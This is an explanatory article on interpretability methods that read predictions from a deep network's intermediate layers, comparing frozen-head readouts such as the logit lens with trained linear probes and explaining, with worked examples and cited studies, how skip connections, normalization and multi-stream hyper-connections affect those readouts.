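# Reading the Intermediate Layers of a Deep Encoder with a Frozen Prediction Head

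## Encoders, prediction heads and the question of what each layer holds

A deep neural network passes its input through many layers, and the user normally sees only the output of the last one. Layer-by-layer readout is a group of methods in interpretability research (the study of what happens inside trained networks) for getting predictions from the earlier layers too. The researcher stops the computation after, say, layer 5 of 24 and turns that layer's output into a prediction. Repeating this at every layer gives a sequence of predictions for one input, which may settle early or keep changing until the last layer.

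Researchers use such sequences to find the layer where a correct answer first appears, to judge whether easy inputs need the full depth of a network, and to diagnose networks that train badly. But a prediction taken from layer 5 depends on the tool that extracts it as well as on the layer.

### The stack and the head

An encoder, in the broad sense, is a stack of layers that turns an input into a representation from which the model computes an answer. The layers, also called blocks, usually share one design and differ in their learned weights. Most current language models use a design called the transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) describes a transformer encoder with six identically structured layers. Each layer has an attention step that moves information between positions in the input and a feed-forward step that processes each position separately.

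A hidden state is the vector, or set of vectors with one for each position, that a network holds after a given layer. A vector is an ordered list of numbers. In the transformer of Vaswani and colleagues, every vector has 512 numbers at every layer. Because the vectors are all the same size, a tool made for those of the last layer will also accept those from layer 3, though the result may not mean anything.

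The prediction head is the last part of the model, and it turns the final hidden state into scores for the possible answers. A linear head has one list of weights per answer. To score an answer, it multiplies each number in the hidden state by the matching weight, adds up the products and adds a fixed offset. The softmax function turns these raw scores, or logits, into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so the probabilities are positive and sum to 1.

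In a simplified example, the head has three classes and the hidden state has two numbers, far fewer than any real hidden state. The final state for one picture is (2, 1).

| Class | Weights | Offset | Score | e to the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| horse | (0, −1) | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |

The model predicts "cat". A language model's head works the same way but with many more classes, one for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has hidden states of 1,600 numbers per position and a vocabulary of 50,257 entries, according to *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist.

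### Skip connections and normalization

In most deep encoders a block does not replace the hidden state. It adds something to it:

h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

Here h_l is the state that enters block l, h_(l+1) is the state that leaves it, and F_l(h_l) is the block update, the vector that the block computes and adds to h_l. A skip connection, or residual connection, carries h_l around the block. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced it in this form for image networks, where the addition requires no extra parameters. In the three-class example, if the state before the last block is (0, 2) and the block update is (2, −1), their sum is the final state (2, 1). Because each block only adds an update to the state it receives, a head made for the final state can often read earlier states too.

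A normalization layer subtracts the mean of a vector's numbers from each number and divides the result by their standard deviation, which brings all vectors to a similar scale. It then multiplies each number by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) proposed this method in *Layer Normalization*.

The formula above holds exactly only if the skip connection passes the hidden state on unchanged and nothing acts on the sum afterwards (He et al., 2016, *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*). The original transformer (Vaswani et al.) breaks the second condition because it normalizes after each addition. GPT-2 and most later language models instead normalize the input to each block's computation, which leaves the skip path clear, and then normalize once more just before the head. A readout has to include that final normalization, so it makes sense to count it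 as part of the head. The formula also fails at the few blocks in image networks that change the size of the hidden state, as He and colleagues note. A linear head made for the final size may not accept vectors from before such a block.

Some recent language models depart further from the formula. DeepSeek-AI's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters that carry several parallel vectors per position in place of one. The update becomes

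X_(l+1) = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)

where X_l holds the parallel vectors as rows, A_l merges them into a single input for the block, C_l spreads the block's output back over them, and B_l mixes them with one another. A head that expects one vector cannot read X_l until something has merged the rows, and there is more than one way to do that. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a smaller open model of this type and point out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream of states and do not transfer directly.

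### Two ways to read a middle layer

One way to read a middle layer is to apply the model's own head to it, frozen so that it keeps its trained values. In the example, the state before the last block is (0, 2). The frozen head gives scores of 0, 2 and −1, which softmax turns into 0.114 for cat, 0.844 for dog and 0.042 for horse. The frozen-head readout at this layer is therefore "dog", and the last block changes it to "cat". *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) applies this procedure to real image classifiers. A vision transformer has an extra vector, called CLS, that its classifier head takes as input. The study feeds the head the CLS vector from each middle layer, applies softmax, and records the first layer at which the correct class has the highest probability.

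The other way is to fit a new classifier, called a trained probe, to the layer's hidden states. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) used probes of the form softmax(W h_k + b), where h_k is the hidden state at layer k. The researcher fits the weights W and offsets b separately for each layer, using examples with known answers. Fitting a probe does not change the network, which is why Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points.

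The frozen head tests whether that same head could already answer from a given layer, while a probe tests whether some simple classifier could. The two tests can give different results for the same layer. Suppose a layer holds, for every picture, the same two numbers as the final state but in reverse order. For the cat picture it holds (1, 2), so the frozen head scores cat at 1 and dog at 2, and gets the picture wrong. The layer contains everything the head needs, but in an order the head cannot use. A probe fitted at that layer can learn the weights in reverse order and will then agree with the final answer on every picture.

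It matters that the probe is simple, because a sufficiently powerful classifier could answer from the pixels alone, as the network itself does. Alain and Bengio recall a theorem of information theory that processing can never add information about the correct answer, so in that strict sense no layer holds more than the raw input. Depth changes how easily a classifier can extract that information. Restricting the probe to a linear classifier makes that ease measurable, though the result then depends on the restriction.

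Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Depth Help?*, put both questions to the same network. Their subject was TabPFN-3, a model that receives a table in which some rows have labels and predicts the labels of the others, without any retraining. It has 24 layers for this task, numbered 0 to 23. Averaged over 72 classification tasks, the results were:

| Layer | Frozen head, accuracy | Fitted linear readout, accuracy |
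|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.804 | 0.822 |
| 23 | 0.874 | 0.856 |

At layer 2 the fitted readout is more accurate than the model's own head, so the early states contain some usable information that the head misses. The head's accuracy then rises by 7.0 percentage points over the depth of the network, while the fitted readout's rises by 3.4. Some of the head's improvement may therefore come from states moving into a form that the head can use. As Gong and colleagues conclude, this change in form cannot explain all of the improvement, because the fitted readouts improve as well.

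The linear probe in the last row can score lower than TabPFN-3's own head because that head is not linear. The head compares each unlabelled row with the labelled ones and predicts from the labels of the most similar ones. The probe was also fitted on half of the query rows in each dataset, which can be few. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks some information, because a different probe or more examples might have found it.

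Both methods measure accessibility, or how well a given readout can recover a piece of information from a layer. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) cautions that accessibility alone does not identify the layers that compute the prediction.

Comparing only the top answers ignores the rest of each probability distribution, so researchers often compare whole distributions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i), which is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as Q gives less probability to answers that are likely under P. If P is the final output of the three-class example (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) and Q is the readout one block earlier (0.114, 0.844, 0.042), KL(P‖Q) is 0.94 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.81. Because the order changes the result, KL divergence is not a true distance, and a study has to state which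 distribution comes first.

The two methods have separate origins. Alain and Bengio proposed their probes in 2016. In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017), Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues applied an image network's final classifier to the outputs of individual residual blocks in its last stage. In 2020, *interpreting GPT* did the equivalent with GPT-2 and named it the logit lens, still the common name for a frozen-head readout in language models.

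### Encoder-only, encoder-decoder and decoder-only models

"Encoder" also has a narrower use in the names of transformer types. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, distinguishes these types by what each position can draw on. In an encoder-only model such as BERT, every position draws on all the others, and the model is trained to predict hidden words from the context on both sides. In a decoder-only model, the type used in today's chat systems, each position draws only on what came before it. An encoder-decoder model such as T5 has two stacks, an encoder that reads the whole input and a decoder that writes the output one token at a time using the encoder's final states.

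A decoder-only model contains an encoder in the broad sense, since its layers turn an input into a representation that a prediction head uses. Much of the evidence about readouts comes from decoder-only models, and there are several reasons to be careful about applying it to other models.

In an encoder-decoder model, no skip connection runs from the encoder to the decoder's output, so the small linear head at the end of the decoder cannot read the encoder's layers. *DecoderLens* (Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2023) instead used the entire decoder as the head and gave it the output of a middle encoder layer in place of the last. A head that large contributes a lot to the output on its own. Given random noise, the decoder of a model trained on logic puzzles still wrote variables and truth values in the correct order. A well-formed answer is therefore weak evidence of what the layer holds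 until someone checks whether it is correct.

The training objective also affects how representations change from layer to layer. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) isolated this effect by training the same architecture on the same data, from the same starting weights, for different tasks. They estimated how much information about the input word remains in that word's vector at each layer. In the left-to-right language model, this information declined steadily as information about the next word built up. In the model trained to predict hidden words, it fell and then recovered in the top two layers. The translation model's encoder lost much less of it. A weak reading from the middle layers of a BERT-like model may therefore reflect a normal stage of processing that a GPT-like model does not have.

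Some patterns hold across model types. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, fitted probes for 58 properties of words, such as frequency and emotional tone, in five encoder-only and five decoder-only models. In both groups, the properties of word use tended to peak in earlier layers than the emotional and sensory ones, but the progression was spread differently over the layers. The best layer for a property fell in the final fifth of the stack in 7.41% of cases for the encoder-only models and 0.86% for the decoder-only ones. Architecture may not fully explain this difference, because the encoder-only models were also much smaller, with at most 570 million parameters compared with at least 14 billion.

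The gap is even wider for tabular models. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) notes that most prominent tabular models are encoder-only, much smaller than language models, unaffected by row order, and trained largely on synthetic tables, which leaves them no facts about the world to memorize. In four of the six models studied, neighbouring layers formed clear groups with similar hidden states, much as in language models, but swapping layers did more damage in the tabular models. The original head also predicted poorly from the early layers, even though heads trained separately for each layer already performed well there.

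## Why skip connections let one head read many layers

In the tabular models of Balef and colleagues, a frozen head can fail on layers that hold plenty of usable information. In many language models and image networks, the same kind of readout gives sensible answers well before the last layer, although nobody trained the head on those states. Skip connections account for much of this success because they make it easy for a network to keep its information in one form from layer to layer. Training adds some pressure to do so, but neither guarantees that the network will.

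### The final state as a running sum

Substituting the block formula h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l) into itself for every later block gives

h_L = h_l + F_l(h_l) + F_(l+1)(h_(l+1)) + … + F_(L−1)(h_(L−1))

where h_L is the final state. So the final state is the state at layer l plus every update after it. If the head is linear, with weights W and offsets b, and nothing normalizes the state first, the final scores split in the same way:

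W h_L + b = (W h_l + b) + W F_l(h_l) + … + W F_(L−1)(h_(L−1))

The term in brackets is the frozen-head readout at layer l. Each remaining term is what one later block adds to the scores. In the cat, dog and horse example, the readout before the last block was 0, 2 and −1, and the last block's update was (2, −1). The head turns that update into +2 for cat, −1 for dog and +1 for horse, giving final scores of 2, 1 and 0. A normalization before the head makes this split inexact, because it divides by a number that depends on the whole sum.

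This follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for a network with random weights as well as for a trained one. A readout therefore differs from the final answer only by the contributions of the later blocks. However, h_l may still contain nothing the head can use, since the later contributions may be large enough to outweigh everything before them. The terms are also not independent, because each block computes its update from the sum so far, so a change to one early update alters all the later ones.

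### Why the layers of a plain network need not share a basis

Whether the head can use h_l depends on the layer's basis, the set of directions in which it writes its information. Two layers share a basis when the same direction means the same thing in both. In a plain network, one without skip connections, nothing ties the basis of one layer to that of the next. Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, write out the simplest case. Reorder the units of a hidden layer with a permutation P, reorder the next layer's weights to match, and the output stays the same:

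W_2 Pᵀ σ(P W_1 x) = W_2 σ(W_1 x)

Here σ is the activation function, a nonlinear function that the network applies to each number separately, and Pᵀ undoes P. This works because reordering the numbers before applying σ gives the same result as reordering them afterwards. As Tatro and colleagues point out, the same does not hold for more general linear maps. But when one block ends in a linear map and the next begins with one, there is no activation function between them, so the second map can undo any rotation the first has applied.

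For example, suppose a network has two possible answers, A and B, and its head uses the two numbers in the hidden state as their scores. Its four successive states are (1, 0), (1, 0.5), (1, 1.5) and (1, 2.5). A second network has the same states, except that the middle two are rotated by 90 degrees, which turns (x, y) into (−y, x). Its last block undoes the rotation.

| State | First network | Probability of B | Second network | Probability of B |
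|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.27 | (1, 0) | 0.27 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | 0.38 | (−0.5, 1) | 0.82 |
| 3 | (1, 1.5) | 0.62 | (−1.5, 1) | 0.92 |
| 4 | (1, 2.5) | 0.82 | (1, 2.5) | 0.82 |

Both networks give the same output and hold the same information at every layer. Yet someone who looked only at the readouts would conclude that the second network predicts B a layer earlier and then becomes slightly less confident. A linear probe fitted to the rotated states could recover the original 0.38 and 0.62.

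In a plain network, the weights on either side absorb the rotation. In a residual network, the skip connection carries the old state through unrotated, so the block has to produce the whole turn as an update. Turning a state by an angle θ takes an update 2 sin(θ/2) times as long as the state, or 1.41 times for 90 degrees. In the example, the first network's three updates have lengths 0.5, 1 and 1. The second network, if it has skip connections, needs updates of (−1.5, 1), (−1, 0) and (2.5, 1.5), with lengths 1.80, 1 and 2.92. It moves the state more than twice as far in total to reach the same answer. Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which tends to discourage such detours.

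Skip connections also restrict how units can be reordered. Tatro and colleagues show that the two layers a skip connection joins must number their units in the same order, because the network adds them unit by unit. The units can still be reordered, but all the layers along the skip path must use the same new order. This doesn't harm a readout, because the head's weights then follow that order as well.

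Orhan and Pitkow (2017), in *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities*, arrived at the same symmetry while studying why skip connections make deep networks easier to train. They trained 20-layer networks on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small colour photographs, and estimated the number of directions in weight space along which the loss, the error measure that training minimizes, is almost flat. For most of training, the plain network had the most flat directions, and a network with extra skip connections between distant layers had the fewest. This supports the basis argument indirectly, because interchangeable units are only one source of flat directions.

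### Block updates tend to lower the loss

So far the argument shows only that a common basis is the cheap option. Jastrzębski and colleagues argue that training actively encourages updates the final head can use. Write 𝓛(h) for the loss that results when the head reads state h. If the update is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

𝓛(h_(l+1)) = 𝓛(h_l + F_l(h_l)) ≈ 𝓛(h_l) + F_l(h_l) · ∂𝓛(h_l)/∂h_l

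The gradient ∂𝓛(h_l)/∂h_l points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Its dot product with the update is negative when the update points at least partly downhill. The error of the approximation grows with the square of the update's length. Repeating the expansion for all later blocks gives

𝓛(h_L) ≈ 𝓛(h_l) + Σ F_j(h_j) · ∂𝓛(h_j)/∂h_j, summed over j from l to L−1

Training lowers the left-hand side, and it can do so by making the dot products on the right-hand side negative. If all of them are negative, the loss of the frozen-head readout falls at every block.

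Suppose B is the correct answer for the first network in the example. At the state (1, 0.5), the loss is −ln 0.38, or 0.97, and the gradient is (0.62, −0.62). The next update is (0, 1), so the formula predicts that the loss will fall by 0.62. It actually falls by 0.50, and the difference comes from the higher-order terms that the approximation leaves out.

The example also shows the argument's weak point, which is that an individual block can raise the loss. In the second network, the block that undoes the rotation adds (2.5, 1.5) where the gradient is (0.08, −0.08). The dot product is +0.08, and the loss rises from 0.08 to 0.20. Training does not prevent this, because it minimizes only the final loss, which is the same in both networks. The dot products can sum to a negative number even when some of them are positive, and the approximation is poor for updates this large anyway. The derivation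 therefore establishes only a tendency, and its strength has to be measured.

Jastrzębski and colleagues measured it in four residual image networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and repeated the main tests on CIFAR-100. Two of the networks, ResNet-110 and a wide ResNet, have three stages of blocks, with a convolution between stages that resizes the state. The other two have no such convolution. One keeps the state the same size through 10 blocks, and the other has three sets of 10 blocks and shrinks the picture by averaging.

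The first test measured the cosine between each block's update and the gradient, which is −1 for opposite directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine was negative for all blocks in all four networks, and more strongly so in the later blocks. In the last block of ResNet-110 it was around −0.1, so only about 1% of the update's squared length lay along the gradient, and most of the update was perpendicular to it. A cosine of −0.1 is still unlikely to be chance, because the state there has 8 × 8 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

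The second test compared the length of each update with that of the state it is added to. In the two networks without convolutions between stages, the first few updates were up to twice as long as the state, and the later ones were much smaller. The difference was smaller in ResNet-110 and the wide ResNet. Jastrzębski and colleagues suggest that the convolutions between stages make some of the changes to the representation, which leaves the blocks to refine it.

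Dropping one block at a time from a trained network gave results consistent with this pattern. Removing one of the first blocks, especially the very first, made accuracy collapse in the two networks with large early updates. Most later blocks could be removed individually with little effect. In the other two networks, no single block was as critical. A later block can tolerate the loss of its predecessor only if it can use the state from one block earlier, so this result is also evidence that the later blocks share a common basis.

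The most direct test applied the final classifier to the state after each block of the last stage. Accuracy rose very gradually from block to block in all four networks. If those blocks wrote in incompatible bases, we would expect accuracy to jump at whichever block converted the state into the basis the classifier uses.

Jastrzębski and colleagues also examined how the last five blocks of ResNet-110 affect borderline pictures, where a change of less than 10% in probability would flip the prediction to or from the correct class. The next block corrected many of these but raised the loss on pictures the network already classified correctly. They then applied the last block 20 more times to its own output, scaling down the update because the states otherwise grew out of control. Accuracy on the borderline test pictures rose from 43% to 53%. With only 51 such pictures on average, that is about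 five more correct answers, and the overall test loss got worse. Still, if a block can usefully process its own output, its input and output must use much the same basis.

### Alignment between blocks

A low loss at each block shows that the head can use the states, but it doesn't directly show that different blocks work in the same directions. Li and Papyan (2024) tested this in *Residual Alignment* by examining the Jacobian of each block's update, the matrix of derivatives ∂F_l/∂h_l, which describes how the update changes when the incoming state changes slightly. A singular value decomposition breaks this matrix into pairs of input and output directions, and each pair has a strength called a singular value. The strongest pairs show which changes to the incoming state affect the update most, and in which directions the update then changes.

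In trained residual networks, Li and Papyan found four regularities, which they call Residual Alignment:

- The successive states for one input lie on a straight line at equal distances.
- The strongest input and output directions match each other, and they match across blocks at different depths.
- In fully connected networks, each Jacobian has at most as many significant directions as there are classes.
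- The largest singular value falls in inverse proportion to depth.

The second of these is the most direct evidence for a common basis. The test was whether the 30 strongest pairs of directions from one block also described the Jacobian of another block. In a 16-block network trained on CIFAR-100, they did for almost every pair of blocks. There was no alignment before training, so the networks learned it.

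Li and Papyan trained pairs of networks that differed only in whether they had skip connections. They used 8 blocks because a 16-block network without skip connections failed to train. The directions aligned across blocks only in the networks with skip connections, while in the others each block matched only itself. Alignment became stronger when training skipped blocks at random, which forces each block to process states from several depths.

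For two classes, the first regularity follows from the others by a short calculation. Suppose the linear description is exact and block i multiplies the part of the state along one fixed unit direction u by 1 + 1/i. The product of these factors over blocks 1 to k−1 is 2/1 × 3/2 × … × k/(k−1) = k. The state that enters block k is then

h_k = h_1 + (k − 1)(u · h_1) u

Every block adds the same vector. With a linear head applied to these states, each score would change by the same amount at every layer, which is close to the most favourable case for a frozen-head readout.

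Real networks are less regular. Li and Papyan measured the Jacobians on training images and found that the pattern of singular values changes near the boundary between classes. They also used strong weight decay, which strengthens the alignment. The study covers only image classifiers and leaves transformers as an open question.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured the angle between successive hidden states in Pythia, a family of open decoder-only language models. The first and last layers turned the state by close to 90 degrees, and the middle layers turned it far less. In the 410-million-parameter model, the middle layers turned the state by close to 0.45 radians (26 degrees) per layer for about 99.6% of tokens. The exceptions were mostly the first tokens of documents, whose states barely moved in the middle of the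 network.

In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turned the state by a smaller angle, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. But updates from neighbouring layers had little correlation, so the states do not follow the straight line seen in Residual Alignment. Liu and colleagues conclude that most layers do similar work and reduce the error by averaging, much as an ensemble of models does.

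The small turns in the middle are encouraging for a readout, but the large last turn is not. Angles alone can't show whether the head can read a state, because a state may turn either when the block adds new information in an unchanged basis or when the basis itself changes. Small turns can also add up, and four turns of 26 degrees in the same plane exceed a right angle. Researchers have measured this kind of gradual drift in language models and correct for it with learned translators.

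### Expanding the network into paths

The running sum treats each block's update as one term, although that update depends on everything before it. A finer expansion separates these dependencies. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, begin with a network whose blocks are all linear, so that F_l(h) = A_l h. With two blocks and no offsets, the final scores are

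W(I + A_2)(I + A_1)h_0 = W h_0 + W A_1 h_0 + W A_2 h_0 + W A_2 A_1 h_0

where I is the identity matrix, which stands for the skip connection. Each term on the right is a path from the input to the head that passes through some blocks and skips the others. A network with L blocks has 2^L such paths.

The frozen-head readout after block l is the sum of all paths that use only the first l blocks. Halfway through a network of 24 linear blocks, it contains 4,096 of the 16,777,216 paths. This count may greatly understate how good the readout is, because a path through many blocks with small updates contributes very little. If every block added 5% of the state it received, those 4,096 paths would account for 56% of the final scores.

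Real blocks are nonlinear, so a block's response to a sum is not the sum of its responses to the parts. Chen and colleagues handle this with jets. The jet of order k of a function at a point is its Taylor polynomial up to the k-th derivative. They expand each block around the separate terms of its input, take a weighted average of the expansions, and call the difference from the block's actual output the remainder. The paths and the remainder therefore always add up to the original network, but the remainder need not shrink as the order increases. For networks whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, an exact first-order expansion exists if the weights of the average may depend on the input.

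The logit lens is the simplest case. It approximates the head's output at the final state h_L by its output at h_l and drops all terms that involve derivatives, which makes it a jet of order zero. The first-order version adds a correction:

head(h_L) ≈ head(h_l) + D(h_l)(h_L − h_l)

where D(h_l) is the head's matrix of derivatives at h_l. Chen and colleagues compared both versions with the final scores in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two families of decoder-only language models, over 100 sentences. The first-order version came closer. But its formula contains the final state h_L, so it is no longer a readout of layer l alone. For a linear head it would reproduce the final scores exactly at every layer, whatever h_l contained.

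In the same experiments, the ordinary logit lens gave less meaningful tokens than the higher-order versions did on the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. Chen and colleagues note that earlier researchers had also seen the ordinary lens fail on this family of models. GPT-Neo has skip connections like those of GPT-2, so skip connections are evidently not enough for a frozen head to read intermediate layers well.

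### What skip connections leave open

Large early updates are one reason for such failures. When a block adds a vector twice as long as the state it received, as happened in two of the networks Jastrzębski and colleagues studied, most of the result is new, and a head suited to later states may extract little from the state before the block. The Taylor argument does not apply here because it assumes small updates.

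Changes of width put a stricter limit on which states the head can read. In ResNet-110, the skip path passes through a convolution between stages, so the running sum then contains only a transformed copy of any earlier state. The stages also differ in width, so the classifier can take only the states of the last stage as input, which has 18 of the network's 54 blocks.

The third reason is that ordinary training does little to constrain the middle states directly. The loss depends only on the final state, so any middle states that lead to the same final state give the same loss. A large rotation requires large updates, but small updates can also make a state unreadable to the head. Suppose the states in the A and B example had a third number to which the head gives no weight. One block could store evidence for B there, and a later block could move it into the second number. Both updates would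 be small. Between the two blocks, the evidence would not affect the frozen head's output, although a probe could find it.

Skip connections therefore allow the head to be compatible with the middle layers, and training usually encourages this. How far the compatibility extends in a given network has to be measured.

### Training the head on intermediate layers

Some models remove most of the doubt by training the head on intermediate states directly. The training objective then becomes a weighted sum of losses,

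total loss = 𝓛(h_L) + Σ λ_l 𝓛(h_l)

in which λ_l sets how much the readout at layer l counts. The rotated network from the example would no longer get away with its detour. Its middle readouts happened to favour the right answer when that was B, but they would favour B for many inputs of class A as well. Take an input of class A whose middle state is (1.5, 1). The unrotated network has a loss of 0.47 there. Rotation turns the state into (−1, 1.5), and the loss becomes 2.58. With ordinary training this number has no effect on the weights. With an intermediate loss it does, and training pushes the layer back towards a basis that the head can read.

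Early-exit networks use such losses to make their intermediate answers good, because easy inputs leave the network before the last layer to save computation. Some designs give each exit its own head, which leaves each layer free to keep its own basis, as separately fitted probes would. Others share one head across all exits, which forces the layers into a common basis.

DETR, an object detector that Facebook AI released in 2020, takes the second route. During training, it applies prediction heads with shared weights after every decoder layer and computes a loss for each full set of predictions. These losses are meant to help training, but they also make the heads suit every decoder layer.

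In an ordinary network, a correct answer at layer 6 shows that the computation reached a readable answer by then, even though the network wasn't trained to produce one there. A network with intermediate losses is trained to produce readable answers at earlier layers, so its readouts are more trustworthy as predictions but reveal less about how it would have used its depth without those losses.

### Networks with several parallel streams

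Architectures that change the skip path can help test how much of this reasoning depends on the path's ordinary form. The main example is hyper-connections, which Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Hyper-Connections* as a replacement for residual connections. DeepSeek-V4 gets its parallel vectors, or streams, from a constrained form of them. Zhu, Huang and colleagues wanted partly to avoid representation collapse, in which the states of neighbouring layers become too similar. Similarity between neighbouring layers also helps a frozen head, so the aims of the architecture and the readout partly conflict.

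*Frac-Connections* (2025) compares the inputs of successive layers in versions of OLMoE-7B, an open language model. The inputs were most similar with ordinary skip connections and least similar with hyper-connections. A variant that splits the state into fractions instead of widening it fell in between.

The running sum also changes. In the update X_(l+1) = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l), the matrix B_l mixes the streams at every block, so an intermediate state is multiplied by all the later mixing matrices before it reaches the end. In the constrained version, called manifold-constrained hyper-connections, B_l has no negative entries and each of its rows and columns sums to 1. Mixing then leaves the average of the streams unchanged, so the average at the next layer is the old average plus a multiple of the block's output. A linear head that reads the average therefore still reads a running sum,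 but this is not guaranteed for a head that reads particular streams or weights them unequally.

Several groups have measured how much trained models mix their streams. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, studied small four-stream language models and found that B_l is close to the identity after the earliest layers, so the streams mostly stay separate. A single stream supplied most of the input to the blocks and received most of their output. When they fixed the mixing to the identity in all layers except every sixth, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) on held-out text similar to the training data went from 26.22 to 25.93 in the medium model and from 24.51 to 24.54 in the large one. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) finds almost no exchange between streams in a 28-layer model with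 0.75 billion parameters.

The pattern is only partly the same at scale. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, examined DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, 43 layers and four streams. They replaced the mixing matrices with the identity in one half of the network at a time:

| Layers without mixing | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0–21 | 41% |
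| 22–42 | 1.9% |

Each stream therefore has something close to an ordinary skip path in the later half, but the mixing is essential in the earlier half. Zhao and colleagues also found that blocks in the first half read mainly from streams 0 and 1, while those in the second half read mainly from streams 2 and 3. Following one stream from start to finish would therefore miss much of what the blocks use.

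If all streams point in nearly the same direction, how they are merged makes little difference to a frozen head's output, because a normalization before the head removes differences in length. In the four-stream baseline of *TPHC* (2026), the streams became more alike with depth and reached an average cosine of 0.985 at the last layer, probably because every block writes multiples of the same output to all streams. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by contrast, the average cosine between streams was 0.404 beyond the first layer, an angle of about 66 degrees, so the merging method could change a readout considerably.

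Even similar streams may not be interchangeable. Peng and colleagues set two of the four streams in their 781-million-parameter model to zero, then restored one. This repaired between 58% and 84% of the damage to the output distribution, measured by KL divergence, depending on which streams they chose. Restoring stream 0 while stream 1 stayed at zero repaired 84%, and the reverse repaired only 59%.

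The clearest evidence on how a head shapes the layers below it comes from Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026). In *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, they added parallel streams to ModernBERT, a recent encoder-only model of the BERT type, and trained it to find relevant documents using two heads, one for matching words and one for matching meanings. When both heads read the average of all streams, the streams stayed very similar through the whole network. When each head read its own half of the streams, the two halves stayed similar through most of the network and grew apart only in the final layers.

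The gradients showed the same pattern. Through most of the network's depth, each head's training signal spread across all the streams, and it concentrated on that head's own streams only near the output. This fits the idea that a head strongly determines the form of the last few states but has much less influence on the middle ones.

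## Applying the frozen head to an earlier layer, step by step

A frozen-head readout takes one run of the network and no training. The procedure is the same for any model whose layers all keep the hidden state at the same size:

1. Run the input through the unchanged model and record its final answer.
2. During the run, store every hidden state h_l, including the final one, h_L.
3. Take one stored state and apply the model's final normalization to it. Compute the mean and standard deviation from this state, not from the final one.
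4. Apply the model's head to the result and turn the scores into probabilities with softmax.
5. Compare these probabilities with the final answer, then repeat from step 3 for the next layer.

In one line, this is

readout_l = softmax(head(norm(h_l)))

The last layer can be used to check the code. When l = L, steps 3 and 4 repeat what the model does at the end of its run, so the readout must match the model's answer up to rounding error. If it doesn't, the code has a mistake. For example, the researcher may have left out the normalization, or applied it twice because the software had already normalized the last state before storing it. Passing the check shows that the head works as it should, but doesn't show that the earlier readouts mean anything.

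Leaving out the normalization at earlier layers is a mistake that is easy to miss. Hidden states at different depths can differ greatly in length, and the head has only received normalized ones. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the state is ten times shorter and isn't rescaled, a head without offsets gives scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.367, 0.332 and 0.301. The prediction then looks much less certain, although the state points in the same direction.

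For step 5, the simplest measure is whether the layer's top answer matches the final one. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) is more lenient and counts a layer as correct if the model's final top token is among that layer's top three. By this measure, the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that accepts audio, reach 40% accuracy, and the layers after 21 approach 100%. The accuracy of a second audio model, Kimi-Audio, stays at zero until layer 19.

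A language model predicts a next token at every position of its input, so researchers usually show the readouts as a grid of layers and positions. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) built a browser tool for non-experts around such a grid. In their example, a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, "France" ranks first and "Paris" third in the layer 20 readout at the word "Tower". Neither word is a likely continuation of "The Eiffel Tower", so this readout probably reflects an association with the tower more than a prediction of the next word. Lincroft and colleagues also warn that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10.

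### Setting the later updates to zero

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) writes the final state as h_l plus the updates from all later blocks. Setting those updates to zero makes the model's output head(norm(h_l)), which is the readout at layer l. The readout is therefore the exact output of a network without the blocks from l onwards.

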